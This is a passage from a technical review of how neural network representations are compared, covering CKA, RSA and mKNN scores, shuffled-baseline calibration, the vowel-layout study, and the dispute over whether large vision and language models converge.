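The restriction to dogs may explain less of this result than the entrants suggest. A rival entry, *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection*, picked images that models disagreed on without limiting them to one category, and reached 0.46. Both entries searched for disagreement, and neither gives a score for a random sample of dog images. *Dogs aren’t Cars* also goes too far in claiming that using only dogs removes the categorical signal entirely, because the breeds are themselves categories that many of the models learned to tell apart during training.

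In the other track, entrants had to choose the 20 models with the most similar representations. The search in the winning entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, selected mostly small convolutional networks, though the entrants had expected vision transformers to win. The selected models had an average CKA of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the organizers' baseline. The entrants suggest that small networks have little capacity for anything beyond what the task requires, so they learn similar representations. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing large and small versions of the same design. Both entries received only a light review.

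### Whether similarities carry over to other datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* examined the choice of images more systematically, using 23 datasets. The models' pairwise CKA scores on one dataset correlated with those on another at 0.756 on average. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this correlation implies that changing the dataset reverses which of two model pairs has the higher score about 23% of the time.

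The training objective mattered most. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best from one dataset to another. Similarities between models trained on class labels and models trained on captioned images carried over worst. The researchers suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, so it behaves less predictably on images outside them. They could not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data, because only the caption-trained models had learned from the largest collections. The dataset used for the comparison also mattered, as similarities measured on photographs of aircraft or on medical images hardly matched those measured on any other dataset.

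The choice of dataset also affects whether models with similar representations have similar accuracy. They usually did on datasets with a single subject, such as flowers. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. A finding on one dataset that more accurate models are more alike may therefore not hold on another.

### Vowels with a known layout

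These studies show that scores depend on the inputs, but they don't show which inputs give the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels because their correct arrangement is known independently of the networks. Phoneticians have measured the positions of vowels in a two-dimensional acoustic space since the 1950s. The coordinates are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which depend mainly on the height of the tongue and how far back it is.

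The study covers 15 languages, each with 5 to 28 vowel categories, and 27 representations of the same recordings. For each representation, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged all instances of each vowel into one row and used RSA to compare the distances between vowels with the acoustic distances. The median score was 0.90 for eight pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for three standard spectral descriptions of sound that involve no learning, and 0.50 for nine untrained networks. A vision model given the sound as pictures scored 0.33. The main question was by how much the pre-trained models outscored the spectral descriptions.

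To test how the choice of vowels affected the gap between one pre-trained model and one spectral description, researchers drew 500 random subsets of several sizes from the 28 English vowels and computed the gap for each subset.

| Vowels compared | Mean gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
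| 28 | 0.059 | – |

If two analysts each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, which is larger than the 0.0545 gap they want to measure. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changes the mean gap by 0.005, which is within its standard error. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of vowels matters but the number does not.

The second half of that conclusion holds only for the average gap. The result depends much less on which vowels are included when the set is larger. If the gaps were normally distributed, the spectral description would come out ahead in about 35% of subsets of five vowels, 10% of subsets of 12, and under 1% of subsets of 20. A result from five vowels is therefore weak evidence about the language as a whole, though it may be correct for those five.

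The researchers also restricted the analysis to subsets about as spread out as real vowel systems, because an analyst would not pick vowels at random. This lowered the standard deviation for five vowels from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the gap. Four statistics summarizing how well a subset covers the acoustic space explained only a tenth of the variation. The researchers therefore recommend that papers list every category compared.

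Grouping the same recordings into fewer categories raised the scores of weak representations more than those of strong ones. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, by 0.12 for the six weakest representations, and by 0.03 for the six strongest. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Phoneticians could defend either grouping, since they disagree about, for example, whether a long and a short vowel belong to the same category.

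### Filters, distances and the best layer

Khaous and Wisniewski measure the effects of all these choices on one scale, where 0% is the median score of the untrained networks and 100% is perfect recovery of the acoustic layout. The pre-trained models outscore the spectral descriptions by 9.4% on this scale.

| Choice | Settings compared | Change in the lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which vowels | Upper and lower quartile of subsets of 14 | 10.7% | 9.5 to 12.1 |
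| Minimum duration | 0 and 100 milliseconds | 8.6% | −4.1 to 21.1 |
| Merging | 28 and 12 categories | 8.3% | −7.9 to 16.6 |
| Distance | Euclidean and cosine | 7.2% | −5.4 to 16.5 |
| Layer | Best layer and a fixed relative depth | −4.9% | −12.0 to −0.8 |
| Projection rank | 2 and 10 dimensions | −4.2% | −18.5 to 8.5 |
| Averaging | Mean and median | 0.8% | −2.5 to 4.0 |

The intervals only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the choice of vowels stands apart from the rest, which they base on its interval being narrow and far from zero. The effect of vowel choice is measured as a gap between quartiles, which can never be negative and can be estimated as precisely as one likes by drawing more subsets. Most of the other rows are signed differences averaged over languages, so their intervals are wide because languages differ. The researchers themselves warn that the two kinds of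 interval are not comparable. The estimates do show that several routine choices can each shift the lead by nearly its full size.

Researchers often discard very short vowels because their acoustic measurements are unreliable. In Polish, the only language where the spectral description had an advantage, raising the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank that advantage from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the filter would matter most in Russian, which shortens many unstressed vowels. The filter discarded the largest share of recordings in Russian, but its effect on the comparison there was only the fourth largest. Across the languages, how unevenly the filter removed vowels barely correlated with how much it changed the comparison (0.12). An analyst therefore has to rerun the comparison at several thresholds to learn whether the filter matters.

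The distance and the projection rank (the number of dimensions kept before comparing) also affected the conclusion about whether RSA scores rise faster than CKA scores as the number of vowels grows. In four of the five tested combinations of projection rank and range of set sizes, switching between Euclidean and cosine distance changed whether the difference was statistically significant. Two combinations were significant only with Euclidean distance, and two only with cosine. None of these changes was a full reversal, in which the two distances would give significant differences in opposite directions.

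Choosing the best layer favours deep models. Most of the pre-trained models have 25 layers, while a spectral description has only one, so the highest of 25 scores is compared with a single score. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46% of the typical margin. They found a similar problem in vision, using computer-generated shapes whose true arrangement is known exactly. One of 12 comparisons between trained models and simple baselines was in doubt when they used each model's best layer, but five were in doubt when they used the same relative depth for every model. At that fixed depth, raw pixels scored higher than all three trained models. However, fixing the depth can miss the relevant layer, which may lie elsewhere in some models. Shuffled data can also be used to correct for the advantage of having more layers to choose from.

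### Which rankings survive

The ranking of the models was fairly stable. The rankings of the eight representations tested correlated at 0.92 between the two extremes of the duration filter, and the rankings of all 27 correlated at 0.93 between the two distances. Rankings from two random sets of 14 English vowels also correlated at 0.93. Part of that stability comes from easy comparisons, such as a trained model against an untrained one. Without the untrained networks and the vision model, the correlation was 0.84 for 14 vowels but only 0.31 for five. This matters for Spanish, which has only five vowels in this dataset.

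Rankings of the languages were much less stable. When languages were ranked by how well the representations captured their vowels, the rankings from the two distances correlated at only 0.43. When they were ranked by a pre-trained model's lead over a spectral description, the rankings before and after changing either the distance or the duration filter correlated at about 0.5. A claim that a speech model represents one language better than another is therefore sensitive to these settings, even where the model's lead over other models is stable.

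The title's claim that a better metric will not help is also too broad for rankings. On English, the RSA and Procrustes rankings of the 16 trained and non-learned representations had a correlation of 0.64, lower than the 0.84 between rankings from two sets of 14 vowels. The choice of measure therefore changed the order of the models more than the choice of vowels did, except when the vowel sets were very small.

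Khaous and Wisniewski limit their numerical results to vowels. They tested vowel selection and merging only in English, the one language with enough categories, and tested duration on only eight of the 27 representations. Layer was the only one of these choices that they tested outside speech. Grouping isn't an issue when each row is a single input, as in most comparisons between networks, but researchers must always decide which inputs to include.

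### Structure that the inputs already have

Two systems that respond to different features can also get a high similarity score if those features happen to vary together across the chosen inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. For example, one system might respond only to shape and another only to how shiny a surface is. If objects with similar shapes are also similarly shiny, both systems give the same pattern of distances.

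In one experiment, researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies with one added pixel, whose position revealed the class. The networks trained with the pixel classified perfectly when it was present and close to chance when it was absent, so they had learned almost nothing else. When the researchers arranged the pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two ordinary networks. With other pixel arrangements, it was much lower.

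In a similar test with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network trained on natural images did. A later abstract, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, uses such results to question whether networks with high RSA scores should be called good models of biological vision.

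In these experiments, RSA correctly measured the distances as similar, but it would be a mistake to infer that the systems use the same features. The researchers deliberately copied the target's distances, which makes a match far more likely than it would be by accident. They argue that ordinary categories can have a similar effect, because dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three. Changing the inputs can expose the problem. Without the added pixel, all the networks that relied on it scored low against the ordinary network.

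Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a statistical correction. They compute a Gram matrix K⁰ from the raw inputs, such as the pixel values, and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's Gram matrix:

K′ = K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ‖K⁰‖²

Here ⟨K⁰, K⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The correction is a linear regression of one table on the other. The remainder may not be a valid Gram matrix, so the method removes its negative eigenvalues and rescales it before computing CKA. The corrected score keeps the usual invariance to rotation and overall scale.

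Their main illustration compared the first layers of image networks on 20 photographs. Two networks scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the fine-tuned pair scored higher, as expected. Ordinary CKA is biased upward when there are so few images, which may explain part of the high uncorrected score.

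The correction worked much better in early layers than in late ones. Cui and colleagues tested whether they could use CKA to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, they identified all 50 pairs with the corrected score, but none or 28% with the ordinary score, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, they identified at most 4% with the corrected score. The correction may fail there, or the trained networks may really differ, since they had learned from different sets of images.

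Other tests gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on four languages, expecting it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between CKA and similarity to English rose from −0.36 to 0.92 after the correction. But with only four languages, the correlation depends on the order of a few values, and English is a debatable reference point because the original model was already multilingual. In a similar test with four kinds of image, the correlation rose only from 0.80 to 0.90. When the researchers tested whether similar networks have similar accuracy on distorted images, the correlation barely changed, from 0.139 to 0.145.

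The method assumes that the input structure adds linearly to each network's Gram matrix, which Cui and colleagues consider less certain in deep layers. It also changes what the comparison measures, because it removes the real similarity that two networks share when both preserve the layout of their inputs.

The regression also removes only the structure an analyst has measured, so Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) warn in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that regressing out confounds may not prevent false conclusions. For example, adding a single pixel hardly changes a Gram matrix of pixel values, so regressing out that matrix would leave the pixel's effect almost unchanged. Pixel values also miss most of the difference between dogs and cars. To remove agreement on known categories, an analyst can instead subtract each category's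 mean response before computing CKA, which leaves only the variation within categories.

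## Shuffled baselines and the dispute over whether large models converge

The claim that large neural networks are converging is based on similarity scores, and much of the dispute is about what score two unrelated networks would get.

Huh and colleagues based the claim on mKNN scores with k = 10 between vision and language models. They used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and kept the highest score over all pairs of layers. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). They represented each caption by the average over its tokens, clipped activations above the 95th percentile because transformers produce a few extreme values, and scaled every representation to length 1. The highest score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

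mKNN tests only part of their hypothesis. In its idealized form, the hypothesis is that models that learn the same statistics of the world end up with the same Gram matrix, which fixes the distances between all inputs. mKNN checks only which ten inputs are closest to each input. Results in an appendix to the same paper already suggested that this difference matters. When they restricted CKA to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models, the trend was clear if few neighbours counted but inconclusive if all of them did, which is ordinary CKA.

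### Setting the zero point by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level of any measure from the data themselves. For two representation matrices X and Y, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the score s with the rows of X and Y in their true order.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image's response in one network meets the response to a random image in the other, and recompute the score. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
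3. Sort the shuffled scores together with s and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold t. With 200 shuffles, t is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

Shuffling leaves each network's responses intact, so the network's width, dominant directions and outliers affect the shuffled scores much as they affect the real one. If the networks are unrelated, s exceeds t at most 5% of the time, whatever the measure. This guarantee requires every pairing of the inputs to be equally likely when the networks are unrelated. Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from the same video, break this assumption, so the analyst has to shuffle in a way that accounts for the groups.

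Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52, and two large models have a score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.66. The calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17, for the small models and (0.70 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or 0.12, for the large models.

Dividing by 1 − t is well justified for linear CKA because the score s is approximately c + (1 − c)t, where c is the true similarity. Solving for c gives (s − t)/(1 − t). In the earlier example of two networks with 1,000 neurons each that share 20% of their variance, CKA with 1,000 inputs is about 0.60 and the chance baseline is 0.50. The calibrated score is therefore 0.20, which is correct, whereas subtracting the baseline without dividing would give 0.10.

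Calibrated CKA matches debiased CKA only if the two networks have the same effective dimension. Suppose two networks have sample participation ratios of 20 and 500, the debiased CKA between them is 0.30, and there are 1,001 inputs. The baseline is √(20 · 500)/1,000, or 0.10, ordinary CKA is 0.31, and the calibrated score is 0.23. Two networks with participation ratios of 100 each have the same baseline and the same debiased CKA, but their calibrated score is 0.30. Calibrated CKA therefore gives lower scores to pairs whose effective dimensions differ. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matches debiased CKA, but they checked this on simulated networks of equal width, where the lower scores would not appear.

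They also tried other corrections, such as subtracting the average shuffled score or dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. Dividing by the standard deviation caused problems when the shuffled scores were skewed. The other corrections gave unrelated data a score near zero, but they can still rank related networks differently. For example, a score of 0.60 with a baseline of 0.50 ranks above a score of 0.89 with a baseline of 0.80 if the analyst only subtracts the baseline (0.10 against 0.09), but below it if the analyst then divides by the gap between the baseline and the maximum score of 1 (0.20 against 0.45).

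### The best of many layer pairs

A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 layer pairs. The highest of 768 scores tends to be above average even if the models are unrelated. If the scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the maximum would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 pairs and 3.9 for 10,000. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so their best score tends to be higher even when their representations are no more similar.

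Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. They shuffle the inputs of one model, apply the same shuffle to all of its layers, compute the score for every layer pair and take the maximum. They repeat this many times and set the threshold from the resulting maxima. Neighbouring layers respond in similar ways, so their chance scores are correlated. Shuffling each layer separately would remove that correlation and usually make the chance maximum too high. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the best one does not work, because with 768 unrelated pairs, about 38 would exceed their own 95% thresholds on average, and the search would pick one of those.

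With 1,024 inputs, though, chance adds very little to CKA. The standard deviation of debiased CKA for unrelated Gaussian data is about 0.0014 at this size, and Shi and colleagues prove that it is the same under shuffling for any representations. The figure for ordinary CKA is no larger. Among a thousand layer pairs, the largest gain from chance should be about 0.01 at most. Differences between the layers' baselines can be much bigger. The baseline is 0.01 for two layers with participation ratios of 10 and 0.29 for two layers with ratios of 300. A deep model is more likely to contain a layer with a high effective dimension, which then largely determines the shuffled maximum. At this sample size, the depth problem for CKA is therefore mostly a result of the width problem.

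Neither problem is serious for mKNN. Its baseline is about 0.01 for every layer pair. If the errors for different inputs are roughly independent, its standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.001, so the threshold for the maximum is around 0.013. One vision and language pair scored 0.143 on these data, which the correction lowers to 0.132.

### Results for 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 images and captions and the same search over layers. They correlated each measure with the language models' ability, before and after calibration. Procrustes distance takes much longer to recompute for every shuffle, so they computed it with only the four DINOv2 vision models. They also used this smaller set for the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA.

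| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA (as RV coefficient) | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The conclusions were the same with thresholds at 90% and 99%. Gröger and colleagues also compared language models with video models and found the same contrast between CKA and mKNN, although the mKNN trend appeared only for the larger video models. They propose that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

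The mKNN correlation is almost certain to remain stable in this test because the threshold t is nearly the same for all model pairs. When t is constant, calibration applies the same linear formula to every score, which does not change a correlation. The result rules out a rising chance level as the cause of the mKNN trend, but it is not additional evidence for convergence. The CKA correlation falls because its threshold differs between model pairs and tends to be higher for more capable models.

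A correlation of 0.45 is also not close to zero. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, and if those are the independent observations, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The calibrated scores are compatible with either no global trend or a strong one. Vision and language models do show global similarity, and the dispute is about whether it grows with ability. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both the global and local measures, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow.

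The result for debiased CKA is hard to explain. Its baseline is zero for every layer pair, so calibration should barely change its trend, yet calibration lowers the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues, who used some of the same models, found that calibration changed the trend of debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in any model family. They measured trends within families rather than across them, but that does not obviously explain the difference. The discrepancy matters because a trend of 0.65 in a measure without a width bias would be evidence for global convergence.

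Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They base this on CKA with a narrow RBF kernel (σ = 0.1), which gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near zero. With a kernel this narrow, 1,024 inputs may be too few to reveal agreement even if it exists. With σ = 0.5, the models agreed more than expected by chance, although the trend flattened for the larger models.

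### Another explanation for the effect of width

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt the theory behind the width correction. Gröger and colleagues derive the rise in CKA from matrices of independent random numbers, and real representations are far from random. Bangachev and colleagues suppose that each input is a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction in the representation. A wider network can place these directions closer to right angles, so they interfere less and the distances between its representations reflect shared attributes more faithfully. As evidence, they extracted dictionaries of attribute directions from 30 models and found less overlap between directions in the wider models, though the raw representations did not show this pattern.

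Their objection applies to the derivation more than to the correction. Shuffling real responses does not assume that the values are independent, and the formula for the average shuffled CKA holds for any pair of representation matrices. If wider networks represent shared attributes more faithfully, the extra similarity depends on the correct pairing of inputs. Shuffling breaks that pairing, so the extra similarity is not included in the threshold and should remain in the calibrated score. It can exist alongside the chance similarity that the correction removes.

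The same model could explain why neighbours match better across networks than distances do. Inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good network. How strongly each attribute counts depends on the network's training, so distances vary between networks, but most close neighbours stay close.

### Newer language models

The language models in the original comparison are now old. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, from November 2026, tests 21 language models, including newer ones, against the vision model DINOv3. It measures ability by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The correlation between ability and mKNN was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long, careful descriptions. The DOCCI correlation was still 0.66 after calibration.

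Caption length does not explain the stronger trend, since the correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length. The researchers' explanation, that the captions must be clean and informative, is plausible, although the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 is not large for 21 models. The correlation also depends on which ability is tested. Scores on ARC science questions correlated with mKNN at 0.73, while scores on GSM8K mathematics problems had no significant correlation with it.

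The study also found that, on the Wikipedia data, DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B agreed most at layers 21 and 30 respectively, with an mKNN of 0.143. The final layers never gave the best match, so comparing only final layers would have underestimated the agreement. Keeping about 100 principal components of each representation preserved most of the agreement, although the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Keeping far fewer destroyed it. The shared neighbourhoods therefore depend on many more components than the few that often dominate linear CKA, which may be one reason the two measures disagree.

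Agreement between vision and language models exceeded 0.3 on DOCCI, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Since the study uses only mKNN, it strengthens the case for local convergence but doesn't test global convergence.

### Whether calibration itself can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores. The highest real score and the highest shuffled score can come from different layers. In the invented example below, a small and a large language model each have two layer pairs with a vision model. The baselines are in brackets.

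| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer pair A | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.10) |
| Layer pair B | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.30) |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Calibrated score for pair A | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Both models get their best score from pair A, where the large model is more similar to the vision model even after calibration. The threshold, however, comes from pair B, whose baseline has doubled. Calibrating the maximum therefore subtracts B's baseline from A's score, which makes the large model appear less similar to the vision model than the other model does.

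The calibrated maximum is still valid as a significance test. It tests whether a search over all layers of unrelated models could have produced a score this high, and in the example such a search could not. It works less well as a measure of how similar the models are, which is needed to establish a trend.

Shi and colleagues examined four families of language models to see whether this happens in practice. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between language model size and maximum CKA, then averaged the correlations over the vision models.

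| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold was close to the largest baseline of any layer pair. Shi and colleagues could forecast the threshold for three of the families from the features of single models, before comparing any of the new models with a vision model. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the trend remained, although they had predicted that it would drop there too.

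The calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families when the layers were fixed in advance, either in the middle of the models or at the end. This is the best evidence that the search over layers contributes to the loss of the trend, but the search does not fully explain it. If mismatched layers were the whole problem, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should have restored the trend on LLaMA-1, as Shi and colleagues had predicted. Instead, the trend was −0.88.

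The reversal on LLaMA-1 also rests on very little data. The test includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and three models can be ordered in six ways, so no trend among them can have an exact p-value below 1/6. The same is true of OpenLLaMA. In both families, larger models are also deeper and wider, so it is impossible to separate the effects of size, depth and width.

Clipping extreme activations affected the local measure, mKNN, as much as the global one, CKA. Huh and colleagues clipped them before scaling each response to length 1. When Shi and colleagues omitted the clipping, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. Shi and colleagues had already subtracted the average shuffled score, but no calibration against shuffled inputs could have revealed the problem, because clipping changes how similar the representations are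 as well as their chance level. At least in this model family and at this depth, the local trend survives calibration but depends on how the analyst treats outliers.

### Agreement on a spanning tree

CKA considers all pairs of inputs and depends on the sizes of their inner products, while mKNN considers only close pairs and depends only on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores the sizes of distances.

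You and colleagues use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs, it has 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same search over layers and the same calibration, this score generally rose with model size. It followed mKNN closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales.

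Here too, calibration was unlikely to remove the trend, because the baseline is about 0.002 for every layer pair. After shuffling, two spanning trees share about two links on average, whichever networks they come from.

It is more doubtful that the tree is a global measure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because if that link were missing, adding it would close a loop, and the input's other, longer link in the loop could be removed. Shi and colleagues examined 136 pairs of vision and language models on 2,047 inputs and found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. They conclude that the measure mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1.

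Nearest-neighbour links make up 88% of the shared links, but they also make up 84% to 85% of each tree, so they are only slightly overrepresented. By these figures, the remaining links, which join separate clusters, are shared about three quarters as often. Models therefore agree on some of the connections between clusters, and in at least 93% of the pairs they did so more than expected by chance. It is unclear whether agreement on these connections grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend was 0.57 at the last layer, with a corrected p-value of 0.23.

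You and colleagues also tested whether models agree on distances by giving each shared neighbour or tree link a weight that falls as the two models' distances for it diverge. The setting τ controls how fast the weight falls. A 10% difference in distance reduces it to 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and to almost zero at τ = 0.01. The scores fell by similar proportions for neighbours and tree links, to 39% and 35% of their original values at τ = 0.1 and to about 6% at τ = 0.01. You and colleagues point out that this fall follows from the definition. The trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative.

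That result is evidence against convergence on exact distances, but a very strict τ may require more precision than 1,024 noisy responses can provide. The strictest setting tested, τ = 0.0001, gives much weight only to distances that match to within a few hundredths of a percent. At that setting, 90% of the model pairs still agreed significantly on neighbours and 40% on tree links. Part of this gap may come from the number of links, since ten neighbours for each input provide about ten times as many comparisons as the tree.

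### The evidence for global convergence

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared pairs of language models with a version of RSA that gives more weight to nearby inputs. The score was about 0.10 when only the closest 0.5% of inputs counted as neighbours, 0.31 at 20%, and 0.53 when all pairs counted equally. Language models thus appear to agree more on the overall layout than on fine detail, the reverse of what one might expect from the Aristotelian hypothesis. Wu and Khosla note that this does not contradict the hypothesis, because they measured how much models agree and did not test whether agreement grows with ability.

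The size of their contrast depends partly on an uncorrected baseline. Their rule keeps a pair of inputs if it is close in either model. When the models are unrelated, most selected pairs are close in one model and at an arbitrary distance in the other. This produces a negative correlation, about −0.6 if distance ranks are otherwise evenly spread, so a local score of 0.10 is further above chance than it looks. Their alternative weighting, which favours pairs that are close in both models, avoids this problem and still gave lower scores for local agreement. However, distances vary less among nearby pairs than among pairs in general, so the same amount of noise disturbs their order more.

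Whether vision and language models converge globally remains an open question. The rise in ordinary CKA cannot support convergence, because the chance baseline rises along with the scores. The weaker trend after calibration does not refute it, because the outcome depends on which layers supply the threshold, and a moderate trend could easily go undetected in a sample of a dozen older language models. Gröger and colleagues claim only that they found little evidence for global convergence. A more direct test would measure debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance, in a larger set of models whose width does not simply increase with their ability. It would have to be run both with and without clipping, because clipping affected the results for BLOOMZ.

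## When the choice of measure changes the ranking of models

CKA and mKNN lead to different conclusions about whether large models converge, and calibration has not settled which to trust. Some researchers therefore test the measures themselves by collecting networks that differ in known ways and checking which measure's scores reflect those differences.

### Distances and differences in accuracy

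In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). They wanted a measure that responds to changes in what a network can do and ignores other changes. They began with two informal tests on BERT, an early Transformer language model with 768 neurons per layer.

One test compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such networks were farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 in the same network. Under Procrustes distance, they were closer to each other than two layers of a single network only when those layers were at least four or five steps apart.

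The other test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between networks with different starting weights. At each stage, a linear classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the distance stood out | Classifier accuracy by then |
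|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formulas explain why CKA reacts so late. If only the k largest components of X remain, the similarities to the original are

linear CKA = √( (λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / Σλᵢ² )

Procrustes similarity = √( (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / Σλᵢ )

When a representation has one component of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, deleting the hundred weak components leaves its similarity to the original at 0.995 by CKA but lowers it to 0.71 by Procrustes. Both measures use the same centered and rescaled data, so the difference comes from the measures themselves.

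For the main benchmark, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate network in each collection as a reference. They computed every other network's distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
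| Layer and starting weights | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

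Procrustes distance came first in only one of the six rows but never came last, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for that consistency. Its lead on average is small and depends on which tests are included. Without the deletion test and the word-overlap test, CKA has the higher average, at 0.53 against 0.52. CKA was also slightly ahead on images, at 0.307 against 0.303. Of the benchmark's 30,480 comparisons, 87% belong to one image test, on distorted photographs, where neither CKA nor Procrustes correlated with accuracy above 0.06.

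Changing the random seed can also affect how a network behaves. On the word-overlap test, networks that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged from nearly 0% to almost 60% accuracy. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to seeds, tracked these differences in accuracy best.

### Six tests and 24 measures

A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), compared 24 measures on images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another) and found that none was best overall. The current version covers 14 network designs and seven datasets. Two of its six tests check whether the distance between networks correlates with their difference in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others use groups of networks trained on partly random labels, on data with a planted shortcut, or on different amounts of altered data. A good measure should give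 higher similarity scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups. The last test checks whether layers of one network become less similar the farther apart they are.

Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It resembles mKNN, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear on at least one of the two lists. Procrustes distance stayed in the top half throughout, which agrees with the earlier benchmark.

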